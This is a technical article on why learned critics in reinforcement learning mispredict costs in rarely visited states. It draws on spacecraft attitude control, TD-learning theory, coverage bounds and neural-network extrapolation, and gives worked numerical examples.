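# Errors of learned value functions in rarely visited states, and the safety of learned controllers

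## Critics, temporal-difference errors and attitude control

Reinforcement learning methods find a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions on a system, usually a simulated one, records the penalty for each action, and shifts towards actions with lower penalties. Most such programs also train a critic, a neural network that predicts the total penalty still to come. Training fits the critic to the states that come up, so in other states it has to extrapolate, and its predictions can be badly wrong. A typical example is a spacecraft tumbling far from its commanded orientation, when the operators badly need the controller to work.

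Attitude control, which means controlling the direction a vehicle points in space, suits the study of this problem because a few equations describe the physics and the bad states are easy to specify. In *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 203 papers that apply reinforcement learning to space missions and found that the evidence still comes mostly from simulation.

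### States, costs and predictions

The vocabulary comes from optimal control, and Buşoniu, de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement learning for control*, set it out for engineers. A state $x$ is a set of numbers that describes the system at one moment, complete enough that the past adds nothing to a forecast. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that takes the state and returns an action $u$. Each step brings a cost $c$. The value function of a policy is the discounted sum of all the costs that follow, averaged over whatever is random:

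$$V^{\pi}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k c_k \;\middle|\; x_0 = x\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less, so the sum covers roughly the next $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The action-value function $Q^{\pi}(x,u)$ is the expected cost of taking action $u$ in state $x$ and following $\pi$ afterwards.

Researchers in artificial intelligence usually write all this with rewards, and maximise. A reward is just a negative cost, as Buşoniu and colleagues point out, so nothing but the sign changes. In the cost convention lower is better, and an over-optimistic critic is one whose prediction is too low. (Some control papers mix the two and speak of a "reward" that the controller then minimises.)

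Angles and rotation rates vary continuously, so nobody can tabulate $Q$. The critic approximates it, and a second network, the actor, holds the policy. To train the critic, programmers use a property of the true function, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^{\pi}(x,u) = \mathbb{E}\left[c + \gamma\, Q^{\pi}(x', \pi(x'))\right]$$

Here $x'$ is the next state. The critic's own predictions $\hat{Q}$ will not in general satisfy the equation, and the mismatch on a single observed step is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

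$$\delta = c + \gamma\, \hat{Q}(x', \pi(x')) - \hat{Q}(x,u)$$

Training adjusts $\hat{Q}(x,u)$ to shrink $\delta$. The target includes another prediction by the same critic, which is called bootstrapping, so an error in one state can spread to the predictions for every state that leads there. The Bellman error at $(x,u)$ is the average of $\delta$ over all possible outcomes.

Numbers help here. Liu, Guo and Gill (2026), in *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for a simulated spacecraft with a cost per step of

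$$c = 20\,\sin^2(\theta/2) + 2\,\|\omega\|^2 + 0.1\,\|M\|^2$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between actual and commanded orientation, $\omega$ the angular velocity and $M$ the control torque. They set $\gamma = 0.95$ and started the vehicle at rest, 20° off target. Now take a policy that does nothing at all. With no torque and no disturbance the vehicle stays where it is, and every step costs $20\sin^2(10°) = 0.603$. The true value is therefore exactly $0.603/(1-0.95) = 12.06$. Suppose the critic predicts 10. Then

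$$\delta = 0.603 + 0.95 \times 10 - 10 = 0.103$$

The TD error is positive, meaning that the step turned out dearer than predicted, and training will raise the prediction.

The value error, the gap between the predicted and true values, is about −2.06, which is twenty times the TD error. The critic is equally wrong about the present state and the next one (in this example they are the same state), so most of the shared error cancels in the TD error. A small TD error is therefore weak evidence that the critic is accurate, and using it to bound the value error requires assumptions about which states the data cover.

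The TD error also depends on the scale of the cost. At 150° off target, the same do-nothing policy incurs a cost of 18.7 per step, about 31 times as much. A critic that is 17% too low there, the same relative error as before, produces a TD error of 3.2. Liu and colleagues found a spike in TD error at large attitude errors, but part of any such spike comes from the cost function alone.

### Attitude, rotation rate and torque

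Attitude is the orientation of a vehicle in space. Engineers commonly store it as a unit quaternion, four numbers whose squares add up to one. A rotation by an angle $\theta$ about an axis $n$ (a vector of length one) has the quaternion

$$q = \left(\cos(\theta/2),\; n\,\sin(\theta/2)\right)$$

so the 20° start above has a first component of 0.985. Three angles would be more compact, but they break down at certain orientations and quaternions do not. The price is an ambiguity: $q$ and $-q$ describe the same orientation. A controller that treats them as different can turn a vehicle the long way round to a place it had nearly reached, a fault that engineers call unwinding. Lu and colleagues give an attitude error that is immune to the sign,

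$$e = 2 \arccos\left|q_d^{\mathsf T} q\right|$$

with $q_d$ the commanded quaternion. It is the single rotation angle that separates the two orientations, and it runs from 0° to 180°.

Attitude error is only half of the state. The other half is angular velocity, and torque acts on the velocity, never directly on the angle:

$$I\dot{\omega} = -\omega \times (I\omega) + M + d$$

Here $I$ is the inertia matrix, which measures how hard the vehicle is to spin up about each axis, and $d$ represents the disturbances. A controller has to start braking well before the target, and how early depends on how much torque it has.

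A small satellite has very little torque with which to stop a rotation. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the first AI-based attitude controller to point a satellite in orbit. The satellite, InnoCube, weighs 4.2 kg and turns itself with reaction wheels, small flywheels that push the body one way by spinning up the other way. Each wheel gives at most 2 millinewton-metres of torque. About the axis that is hardest to turn, with an inertia of 0.0428 kg·m², this can change the rotation speed by 2.7° per second every second. Stopping a rotation of 10° per second then takes almost 4 seconds, during which the satellite turns 19°. The braking angle grows with the square of the speed, so stopping from 20° per second takes 7.5 seconds and 75°.

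A saturated actuator is at its limit, so a larger command has no effect. Close to the target, the actuators stay within their limits, the dynamics are nearly linear, and the value function of a well-tuned controller with a quadratic cost is approximately quadratic. Far from the target, where the wheels saturate, the future cost depends on how long the vehicle needs to stop and come back, which gives the value function a different shape. Data collected near the target therefore give the critic very little information about that shape.

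### Why large errors become rare in the controller's own data

InnoCube spent most of its first recorded manoeuvre under the learned controller near its target attitude, although the starting quaternion corresponds to an error of about 149°, close to the 180° maximum. The satellite took 114 seconds to come within 1° of its target on every axis and stayed within that band for the remaining 276 seconds, or 71% of the record. A satellite that made one such turn in a 95-minute orbit would spend about 2% of its time settling, and only part of that at large angles.

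InnoCube's controller did not learn from those data, but the proportions matter a great deal for a controller that does. In Liu, Guo and Gill (2026), *Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes for Interpretation of Online Reinforcement Learning*, a companion to the study with the cost function above, the program updates both networks at every time step from the latest sample. Once a controller of this type holds its target, every update uses a sample with near-zero error. The samples with large errors come from the early episodes, when the policy was still bad.

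In classical theory, Q-learning, the best-known TD method, converges to the optimal action values in a finite problem if the learning rate shrinks suitably and the learner visits every state-action pair infinitely often. Buşoniu and colleagues write that meeting the second condition in practice requires random exploration, plus either a system in which every state is reachable from every other or repeated experiments from "richly selected initial states". A good attitude controller makes this condition harder to meet because it keeps the vehicle near its target attitude.

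Designers can collect more data from rarely visited states by varying the starting conditions, and they differ widely in how far they do this. Djebko and colleagues trained on random target attitudes, and for the final version they also drew the initial rotation rates at random, up to 5° per second per axis. Their last round of training used episodes of 100 one-second steps. In a later series of seven manoeuvres in orbit, the satellite took 44 to 96 seconds to settle, so if training ran at a similar pace, the satellite spent a large share of each episode turning towards its target. Liu and colleagues started every episode from rest at the same 20° and ended it if the attitude error reached 2.8 radians, about 160°, so their data contain large errors only when the controller loses control of the vehicle.

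Both designs use a discount factor of 0.95, but their critics predict rather different things because their time steps differ in length. The factor reaches about 20 steps ahead, which is 20 seconds for InnoCube's wheels. For the simulated spacecraft, which uses 0.01-second steps, it is a fifth of a second, too short for the vehicle to turn by more than about a degree from rest.

### Unusual states, unusual actions and changed dynamics

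People use "out of distribution" for several kinds of problem that are worth distinguishing. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the term means only that there is a mismatch between training and use. The mismatch may come from the initial states, the observations, the dynamics, the reward, or some mixture of these.

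An unusual state is one that rarely appears in the training data, such as one where the vehicle is 150° off target and turning at 15° per second. The critic has to extrapolate over $x$ there. If the vehicle is unchanged, more data from such states would help.

An unusual action can occur in a very familiar state. Suppose a satellite is at rest, 0.5° off target, and the controller applies full torque in the wrong direction. A trained actor never does this, so the critic has no recent data on the result, although the state has appeared in its training data thousands of times. The critic therefore has to extrapolate over the action $u$, and a detector that checks only whether the state looks normal will miss this.

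With changed dynamics, state and action can both be ordinary while the result is not. Lu and colleagues write a faulty actuator as

$$M_{\text{applied}} = (1-e)\,M_{\text{commanded}} + b$$

for each axis, where $e$ is the lost share of its strength and $b$ an unwanted torque that adds to whatever the controller commands. Both can vary with time. InnoCube met a milder case: after power-up its wheels ignored commands for up to about 20 seconds, which the training simulation had not included. A critic fitted to the healthy vehicle may have been accurate everywhere and still be wrong now, because the quantity it predicts has changed. More data from the old vehicle will not help. A replay buffer, the store of past transitions from which many methods draw their training batches, then holds records of a machine that no longer exists.

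One of these categories can lead to another over time, which is probably why they are easy to confuse. *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for detectors of such problems, imitates an abrupt change of mass, friction or actuator gain by multiplying every change of state by a constant and feeding the result back into the simulation. According to *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), the trajectory then drifts into regions on which the policy never trained, so changed dynamics lead to unusual states. In a harder variant, the change appears only when the controller issues one particular action. A detector that uses only states gets an intermittent signal from this, while one that also uses the action gets a clear signal every time.

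### How a wrong critic reaches the vehicle

A critic does not command the wheels itself, so its errors can affect the vehicle only through whatever uses its predictions. This can happen in three ways.

Errors in the critic can reach the controller through the training of the actor. The two Delft spacecraft studies by Liu, Guo and Gill use action-dependent heuristic dynamic programming (ADHDP), which adjusts the actor along the slope $\partial \hat{Q}/\partial u$ to lower the critic's output $\hat{Q}(x, \pi(x))$ in the states encountered. An error that adds the same amount to every action's predicted cost in a state is therefore harmless to the actor in that state, but an error that changes the slope is not. Minimising predicted cost also pushes the actor towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Other algorithms use the critic less directly. InnoCube's training used a variant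 of proximal policy optimisation, in which the critic provides a baseline for judging whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, so errors in the critic distort that judgement.

When a frozen actor flies without its critic, the critic's errors can affect it only through what it learned in training. InnoCube carries only the policy network, a file of about 105 kilobytes, so the critic's predictions for a tumbling satellite cannot influence the wheels. The actor can still be unreliable in rare states, because it extrapolates there as well.

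Lu and colleagues note that only some architectures keep updating their parameters in use. In those, a critic error becomes a control error within the same flight. *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) reports trials of such a controller on a Cessna Citation II business jet. The controller began each trial with no model of the aircraft, identified one from 20 to 25 seconds of test inputs, and used it to compute an estimate of future cost and a policy. Five of the 21 trials missed the design specification. In two of those five the identified model was inverted, and in one of these two the controller's commands were inverted as well. The fault was in the learned model rather than the critic, so the trials are not evidence about critics in rarely visited states. They do show that a bad estimate can quickly affect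 the control surfaces when learning continues in flight. Quiet flights also pose a risk for such controllers, because hours of near-zero error provide updates from only one small region of states.

**Through a planner.** Model predictive control (MPC) simulates a few steps ahead, picks the cheapest sequence of actions, applies the first one and starts again. Something has to stand for the costs beyond the last simulated step, and a learned value function can do that:

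$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i c_i + \gamma^N \hat{V}(x_N)\right]$$

Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, use this scheme for simulated highway driving with a horizon of three steps. If $\hat{V}$ were the exact optimal value function and no constraints applied, any horizon would yield the optimal policy. For an imperfect $\hat{V}$, they cite a result by the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas that planning with it amounts to one step of Newton's method on the Bellman equation. By this result, the resulting policy's value is closer to optimal than $\hat{V}$ is, and a few steps of look-ahead correct much of the error.

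They attach the condition that $\hat{V}$ be a reasonable approximation to start with, which is most in doubt in rarely visited states. Discounting does little to reduce the effect of errors in $\hat{V}$ when the plan is short. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and three steps, the learned estimate still has a weight of 0.86, and the planner will favour a final state whose cost $\hat{V}$ underestimates.

Designers can partly choose how much a controller depends on its critic. The established planner TD-MPC uses a learned value only to score the end of each sampled trajectory. The off-road driving system in *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) applies it at every waypoint, so a local error can affect the score at more points. *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025) reduces this dependence in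 an industrial robot arm, whose planner enforces obstacle avoidance as a hard constraint. The constraint held outside the critic's training distribution because it does not depend on the critic. A wrong critic can still lead the arm to take a poor path, but the planner rules out collisions within the planned steps.

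## Theory: what can be guaranteed where data are scarce

Most theorems about critics bound the average error over the states in the data, weighting each state by how often it occurs. If a controller holds its target nearly all the time, its critic can therefore satisfy such a bound and still be useless when the vehicle is tumbling.

### Averages that common states dominate

The classic guarantee comes from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*. Their critic is linear: it multiplies a fixed list of functions of the state, the features $\phi(x)$, by adjustable weights $w$ and adds up the results. The policy never changes. TD learning adjusts the weights during one endless run, in which the system spends a long-run share $d(x)$ of its time in each state $x$. The size of the critic's error is

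$$\|\hat V - V\|_d = \sqrt{\sum_x d(x)\left(\hat V(x) - V(x)\right)^2}$$

which is a root-mean-square value error with each state weighted by its visits. With suitably shrinking step sizes and features that do not duplicate each other, the weights converge with probability 1. For the form of TD learning in the previous section, which bootstraps from the very next state, the final critic satisfies

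$$\|\hat V - V\|_d \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\min_w \|w^{\mathsf T}\phi - V\|_d$$

The minimum on the right is the error of the best critic that the features can express. Learning from bootstrapped targets therefore gives an error at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as large, or 20 times for a discount factor of 0.95. (A footnote credits V. Papavassiliou with a sharper factor, $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, which is 3.2 for the same discount factor.) The factor is smaller for methods that rely more on observed costs and less on their own predictions, and it falls to 1 for methods that do not bootstrap.

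The implication for a single state takes one line of algebra. Suppose the weighted error is at most $B$, and write $e(x)$ for the value error at $x$. No term of the sum can exceed the whole sum, so $d(x)\,e(x)^2 \le B^2$ and

$$|e(x)| \le \frac{B}{\sqrt{d(x)}}$$

With $B = 1$, a state that takes up 0.0001 of the time can have an error of 100, and one that takes up 0.000001 of the time can have an error of 1,000. The theorem sets no limit on the error for a state that never occurs.

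Even a simple critic can have a small weighted error and a large error in a rare state. Suppose a system has a common state whose true value is 0 and a rare state, with weight 0.0001, whose true value is 100. If the critic must assign the same number to both, the number that minimizes the weighted error is 0.01. The weighted error is then almost exactly 1, which is small compared with 100, but the critic is wrong by 99.99 in the rare state.

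The same argument applies to groups of states. The satellite from the previous section that makes one large turn per orbit spends about 2% of its time settling, so the root-mean-square error over that time can be at most about seven times $B$. The theorem is therefore of some use for manoeuvres that happen every day, but of almost none for a tumble that happens once in a mission.

These results are upper bounds on error, and a critic's actual error can be much smaller. For some rare events, TD learning even has an advantage over averaging complete runs. According to *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, a least-squares version of TD can estimate very small quantities connected with rare events to a fixed relative accuracy, using a number of transitions that grows only polynomially with the number of states. Averaging complete runs can take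 exponentially many. This is probably because bootstrapping builds an estimate from short moves between neighbouring states, so no single run has to go all the way to the event. But the result is for finite chains of states, and the data must still include the moves along the way.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy acknowledged that their proof assumes a fixed policy and a linear critic. An actor in training keeps changing its policy, so the theorem applies only once the policy settles, if it does. For a system with three states and no costs, they constructed a nonlinear critic with one adjustable parameter whose predictions diverge to infinity, even though the data come from the policy being evaluated. They called the example "somewhat contrived" and left open whether neural networks could behave this way.

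### Training on the wrong mix of states

When a value function is learned by bootstrapping, training it on a more even mix of states to address the weighting problem can make its errors much larger.

Data are off-policy if they come from a different distribution than the one the policy under evaluation produces. Examples include a replay buffer of transitions from older policies and a hand-picked set of rare states. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that TD learning with a linear critic can diverge on such data. The conference version, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, states a stronger result, that for any sampling distribution that differs from the policy's own, there are a system and a set of features for which learning diverges.

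A simplified version of their construction shows the mechanism. There are two states, A and B, and no costs, so the true value is 0 everywhere. The critic has one weight $w$ and predicts $w$ in A and $2w$ in B. From either state, the next state is B with probability 0.9 and A with probability 0.1. The average prediction for the next state is therefore $1.9w$, and with a discount factor of 0.95 the target is $1.805w$.

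If $w$ is positive, the target in state A is above the prediction, so an update there raises $w$ by $0.805w$ times the step size on average. In B the target is $0.195w$ below the prediction of $2w$. Because this prediction changes twice as fast as the weight, an update there lowers $w$ by twice that difference, $0.39w$, times the step size. Under the policy's own frequencies, 90% of the updates happen in B. The average change is then $0.1 \times 0.805w - 0.9 \times 0.39w = -0.27w$ times the step size, and the weight shrinks towards its correct value of 0. If 90% of the samples come from A instead, the average change becomes $+0.69w$ times the step size. With a step size of 0.01, the expected weight then grows about 900-fold in a thousand updates.

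State B is now rare in the data, although the policy visits it constantly. Each update on A raises the critic's prediction for B, and the data contain few of the samples that would lower it again. Adding more data in the same proportions does not help.

In the proof, two operations alternate. Applying the Bellman equation shrinks errors in the norm weighted by the policy's own visits, and fitting the features to the result never enlarges errors in the norm weighted by the data. Together they are guaranteed to shrink errors if the two weightings agree, but not if they differ. The theorem shows that some mismatches lead to divergence, though not all do.

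### Coverage, and the freedom to choose where to start

For data from elsewhere to be of use, they have to contain the states that matter. Theorists measure this with a concentrability coefficient, also known as a mismatch coefficient. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use a plain version. Let $\mu(x,u)$ be the share of the data at a state and action, and $\nu(x,u)$ the probability that some policy gets there at some particular step. The coefficient is the smallest $C$ for which

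$$\frac{\nu(x,u)}{\mu(x,u)} \le C$$

holds for every state, every action and every policy. In their guarantee for learning from a fixed set of data, the number of samples grows in proportion to $C/(1-\gamma)^4$. The second factor alone is 160,000 for a discount factor of 0.95. As for $C$, if some policy can reach a particular tumble with probability 0.1, and the data contain that tumble once in 100,000 samples, then $C$ is at least 10,000.

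Some such condition is necessary, because Chen and Jiang proved that if nothing restricts the dynamics, a polynomial number of samples is not enough, even from the most favourable data distribution. Their guarantee also requires completeness, which means that inserting any candidate critic into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation must yield another function that the critic can represent. Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025) remark that it is hard to measure in practice how far coverage and completeness hold. An engineer can rarely compute $C$ for a real vehicle.

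A worst case over all policies is a strict standard. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) illustrates this with a choice between two slot-machine arms. If the data consist mostly of pulls on the good arm, finding a good policy should be easy, yet the coefficient $C$ is huge because some policy would pull the bad arm. Over a long sequence of actions, $C$ can grow exponentially. Later work therefore assumes only that the data cover the states and actions of an optimal policy. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Rashidinejad and colleagues proved in 2021 that this weaker condition is sufficient and also necessary, because where it fails completely, no algorithm can be guaranteed to beat the policy that collected the data.

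*Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) relaxes the standard further by replacing the maximum ratio with the mean square of the ratio over the data, which is never larger than the maximum. If a policy spends 1% of its time in a region that makes up 0.01% of the data, the maximum ratio is 100 and the mean square is about 2.

These refinements give better theorems about average performance, but they help less with safety. An optimal attitude controller that starts near its target never tumbles, so single-policy coverage requires no tumbling data. A collision or a stuck thruster can still make the satellite tumble. The guarantee applies to the usual starting conditions, so it doesn't cover how the controller behaves in a tumble unless someone adds tumbling to those conditions.

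Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, tackled this by letting the designer choose the starting conditions for training. They assume a restart distribution $\mu$, meaning that the program can begin a run in a state drawn from a distribution of its designer's choice. Training continues until, averaged over the states that the policy $\pi$ visits after such restarts, the best available improvement is smaller than some $\epsilon$. The remaining shortfall from the optimal policy $\pi^*$, under the normal starting distribution $D$, is then at most

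$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\max_x \frac{d_{\pi^*,D}(x)}{d_{\pi,\mu}(x)} \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_x \frac{d_{\pi^*,D}(x)}{\mu(x)}$$

with $d_{\pi,\mu}$ the discounted visitation distribution of $\pi$ from restarts in $\mu$, and $d_{\pi^*,D}$ that of the optimal policy from normal starts. (They scale all values by $1-\gamma$.) The same theorem holds with any other starting distribution in place of $D$, including one made up of tumbles. A broad $\mu$ keeps the ratio finite for all of them at once.

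They gave a two-state example of what happens otherwise. The learner starts out spending 80% of its time in state $i$ and 20% in state $j$. Learning in $i$ makes it stay there more often, so the share of time in $j$ falls from 0.2 to $10^{-7}$. Performance then plateaus for millions of steps, because the learner needs to improve in $j$. In much the same way, a controller that has learned to hold its target stops collecting data on large deviations from it, whether or not its critic also forgets earlier data.

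In attitude control, uniform restarts almost never begin near the target, because only 0.2% of all orientations lie within 20° of it and 82% lie more than 90° away. They therefore look poor for ordinary pointing when judged by the right-hand bound. The left-hand bound is more favorable, because a working controller brings the vehicle back from any start, and its runs then cover orientations both near the target and far from it. Kakade and Langford also suggest mixing the normal starts into $\mu$.

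Restarts require a system that can start in any state. A simulator can, and the random target attitudes in InnoCube's training amount to a restart distribution, but a satellite in orbit has only its current run. Restarts also avoid the divergence problem, at least in the original algorithm, which estimates values by following the current policy from each sampled state, without bootstrapping.

Good features can make up for missing data. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes versions of coverage for linear critics that depend on features instead of states. Suppose a cost is proportional to the square of the attitude error $\theta$, and a model's only feature is $\theta^2$. Measurements at 0.35 radians (20°) then determine the cost at 2.8 radians (160°), though any noise in the estimate is 64 times larger there.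 Coverage measured by features is finite in this example, even though the ratio of densities at 2.8 radians is infinite.

This depends on the assumption that the true function is a combination of the features. For example, the attitude term in the cost of Liu, Guo and Gill, $20\sin^2(\theta/2)$, is close to $5\theta^2$ near the target, but at 2.8 radians the quadratic gives 39 and the real cost is 19.4. Until recently, theorists lacked a satisfactory notion of coverage even for linear critics when the only assumption was that the true function is a combination of the features. Amortila and colleagues propose one, feature-dynamics coverage, which is based on how the features evolve from step to step and reduces to the older definitions when completeness also holds.

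### The Bellman error is a poor guide to the value error

Designers can seldom measure the value error, so they look at TD errors instead. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that TD errors reveal little about the value error.

Write $\Delta = \hat Q - Q^{\pi}$ for the value error and $b$ for the Bellman error. Because the true function satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, it drops out when one subtracts:

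$$b(x,u) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(x',u')\right] - \Delta(x,u)$$

So the Bellman error compares two value errors, one here and one a step later, which is why the two nearly cancelled for the do-nothing spacecraft of the previous section. Solving for $\Delta(x,u)$ and substituting again and again gives

$$\Delta(x,u) = -\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\mathbb{E}\left[b(x_k,u_k)\right] = -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d}\left[b\right]$$

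where $d$ is the discounted distribution of the states and actions that follow from $(x,u)$. (Fujimoto and colleagues define the Bellman error with the opposite sign, which removes the minus.) The value error is thus the Bellman error averaged over the whole discounted future and divided by $1-\gamma$. For the do-nothing spacecraft, with a Bellman error of 0.103 at every step, $-0.103/0.05$ gives the value error of −2.06.

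Even when the size of the Bellman errors is known exactly, the size of the value errors can vary widely. If the Bellman errors have an average magnitude of 1 over the states the policy visits and the discount factor is 0.99, the average magnitude of the value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100, and both ends are attainable. A critic that is too high by 1 everywhere has a Bellman error of only 0.01, while one whose errors are $+1$ or $-1$ at random has Bellman errors with an average magnitude of about 1.

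When data are missing, the TD error may be unrelated to the value error. Fujimoto and colleagues show this with a system of two states in which every reward is 0, so all true values are 0. The data contain one transition, from $s_0$ to $s_1$, and none that starts in $s_1$. If the critic predicts $K$ in $s_0$ and $K/\gamma$ in $s_1$, the TD error on that transition is $\gamma \cdot K/\gamma - K = 0$, but the value error in $s_0$ is $K$, which can be any number. Conversely, a critic that correctly predicts 0 in $s_0$ but predicts $K/\gamma$ in $s_1$ has a TD error of $K$ and no value error in $s_0$. They proved that a critic with zero TD error on the data can have an arbitrarily large value error whenever the data lack even one state-action pair that the policy can reach from the data. As the first critic's error in $s_0$ shows, missing data for one state can lead to wrong predictions in states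 that the data do contain.

To test whether this happens in practice, they trained critics for expert policies on a standard benchmark set of five simulated robots. One method, Bellman residual minimisation, reduces the TD error by adjusting both of the predictions in it. Another, fitted Q-evaluation, treats the target as fixed and adjusts only the current prediction, which is how most critics are trained. The data came either from the expert or from increasingly noisy versions of it.

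| Robot and data | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, on-policy | 0.96 | 0.03 | 39 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,376 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, on-policy | 1.11 | 0.06 | 46 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noise 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 138 | 0.03 |
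| Humanoid, noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 484 | 0.10 |

The Bellman errors are mean squares, and the value errors are fractions of the average true value. With residual minimisation on HalfCheetah, the Bellman error falls by a factor of more than 20 as the noise level rises from 0.1 to 0.5, but the value error increases. On the off-policy data, fitted Q-evaluation has a Bellman error 5 to several thousand times larger than residual minimisation does, yet it is more accurate on every data set for all five robots. Fujimoto and colleagues explain that residual minimisation can reduce the Bellman error by distorting the prediction for a next state about which it has no other information. Fitted Q-evaluation treats that prediction as fixed, so its success depends on how well the network generalises during training.

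Even with on-policy data, a lower Bellman error did not always mean a lower value error. With a million transitions from the expert, residual minimisation had the lowest Bellman error and typically the highest value error, though its accuracy was decent. For a single training method on on-policy data, however, the two errors were strongly correlated, so a falling Bellman error within one such run is some evidence of progress. This correlation does not justify using Bellman error to compare different methods or results from different data.

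The robots in these tests move deterministically, so random transitions did not add to the TD error. Chen and Jiang show that in a system with random disturbances, the average squared TD error equals the squared Bellman error plus $\gamma^2$ times the variance of the prediction for the next state. Even a perfect critic therefore produces large TD errors for a vehicle in turbulence. The TD error, whether small or large, does not directly measure the value error. Experiments are needed to determine whether it can still warn of value errors.

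### How networks extrapolate

A critic's prediction in a state far from all data depends on the critic's architecture and on how training shapes it. Theorists have found two regular patterns in these predictions, with different implications.

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Far enough out along a straight line, each unit either always passes on its input or always outputs 0, so the network becomes a linear function. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that the slope along any direction from the origin settles to a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. The proof assumes two layers, squared loss and an idealised form of training in which the network is infinitely wide and the training steps are infinitely small. In experiments with ordinary networks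 of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range almost perfectly, often from close to its edge.

Such a network can't follow a quadratic function beyond its training data, and Xu and colleagues confirmed this in tests. It can follow a linear function if the training data surround the origin in all directions. When they restricted some inputs to one sign, or held one input constant, the network extrapolated badly even though the target was linear. The second case is a concern for any attitude controller trained only from rest about one axis.

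The activation function also affects extrapolation. Networks with tanh units, which level off at −1 and 1, extrapolated well only for tanh-shaped targets. Networks with quadratic units could continue a quadratic with two layers but not with four. The shape of a single unit is an unreliable guide to how the whole network extrapolates. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a network with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that grows linearly on one side and vanishes on the other. The network diverged on both sides, although the shape of GELU suggests it would diverge on only one.

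In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. The predictions drifted towards a constant close to the best prediction possible without using the input, which for squared loss is the average of the training targets. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs aligning poorly with the directions to which the trained weights respond, so that the signal fades from layer to layer until the network's constant terms dominate the output.

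The pattern has exceptions. Adversarial images, which are optimised to fool the network, moved predictions away from the constant. In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, speckled noise did the same, possibly because the network responded to the texture as it does to wrinkles. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet predict when the reversion will occur, and their theory covers an idealised classifier, not a critic that bootstraps.

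The two findings are compatible because they concern different ways of being far from the data. Xu and colleagues increase the size of the input without limit, while Kang and colleagues use high-dimensional inputs and change their pattern but keep their size bounded. Neither finding fits an attitude controller well. Its state has only a few numbers, so the evidence for reversion to a constant may not carry over, except perhaps to a controller that works from camera images. If the attitude enters as a unit quaternion, all orientations are equally far from the origin, so the linear theorem is of little use for large angles. It applies more naturally to angular velocity, which has no such limit.

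If reversion does occur in a critic, it would make the critic underestimate the cost of dangerous states. Kang and colleagues use reversion for safety. Their classifier predicts rewards and reverts to average rewards on unfamiliar inputs, and in their test those averages made abstaining the best option. The critic of a well-behaved controller, however, learns mostly from states near the target, where future costs are close to 0. If it reverts to that average, it predicts almost no cost for a tumbling satellite.

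### One axis, worked through

A vehicle that turns about a single axis is enough to put numbers on this. Let the controller shrink the attitude error by a factor of 0.9 at every step, let the cost be the square of the angle in radians, and let the discount factor be 0.95. The cost then falls by a factor of $0.81$ per step, and the true value is

$$V(\theta) = \theta^2\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(0.95 \times 0.81)^k = \frac{\theta^2}{0.2305} = 4.338\,\theta^2$$

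Suppose the critic has learned the true value function exactly up to 0.35 radians and continues along its tangent beyond that, as a ReLU network might. At 0.35 radians the value is 0.531 and the slope is 3.037, so at 2.8 radians the critic predicts $0.531 + 3.037 \times 2.45 = 7.97$. The true value there is 34.0, so the value error is −26.

One step later the angle is 2.52 radians, where the critic predicts 7.12. The TD error is

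$$\delta = 7.84 + 0.95 \times 7.12 - 7.97 = 6.6$$

or about a quarter of the value error in size. The rest is spread over the following steps: the discounted TD errors along the whole path back to 0.35 radians add up to 26, as the formula of Fujimoto and colleagues requires.

Other critics give quite different combinations at the same angle. The constant critic in the table predicts 0.18 everywhere, which is the average true value if the training angles are spread evenly between 0 and 0.35 radians.

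| Critic | Prediction at 2.8 rad | Value error | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues along its tangent | 7.97 | −26.0 | 6.6 |
| Reverts to the training average | 0.18 | −33.8 | 7.8 |
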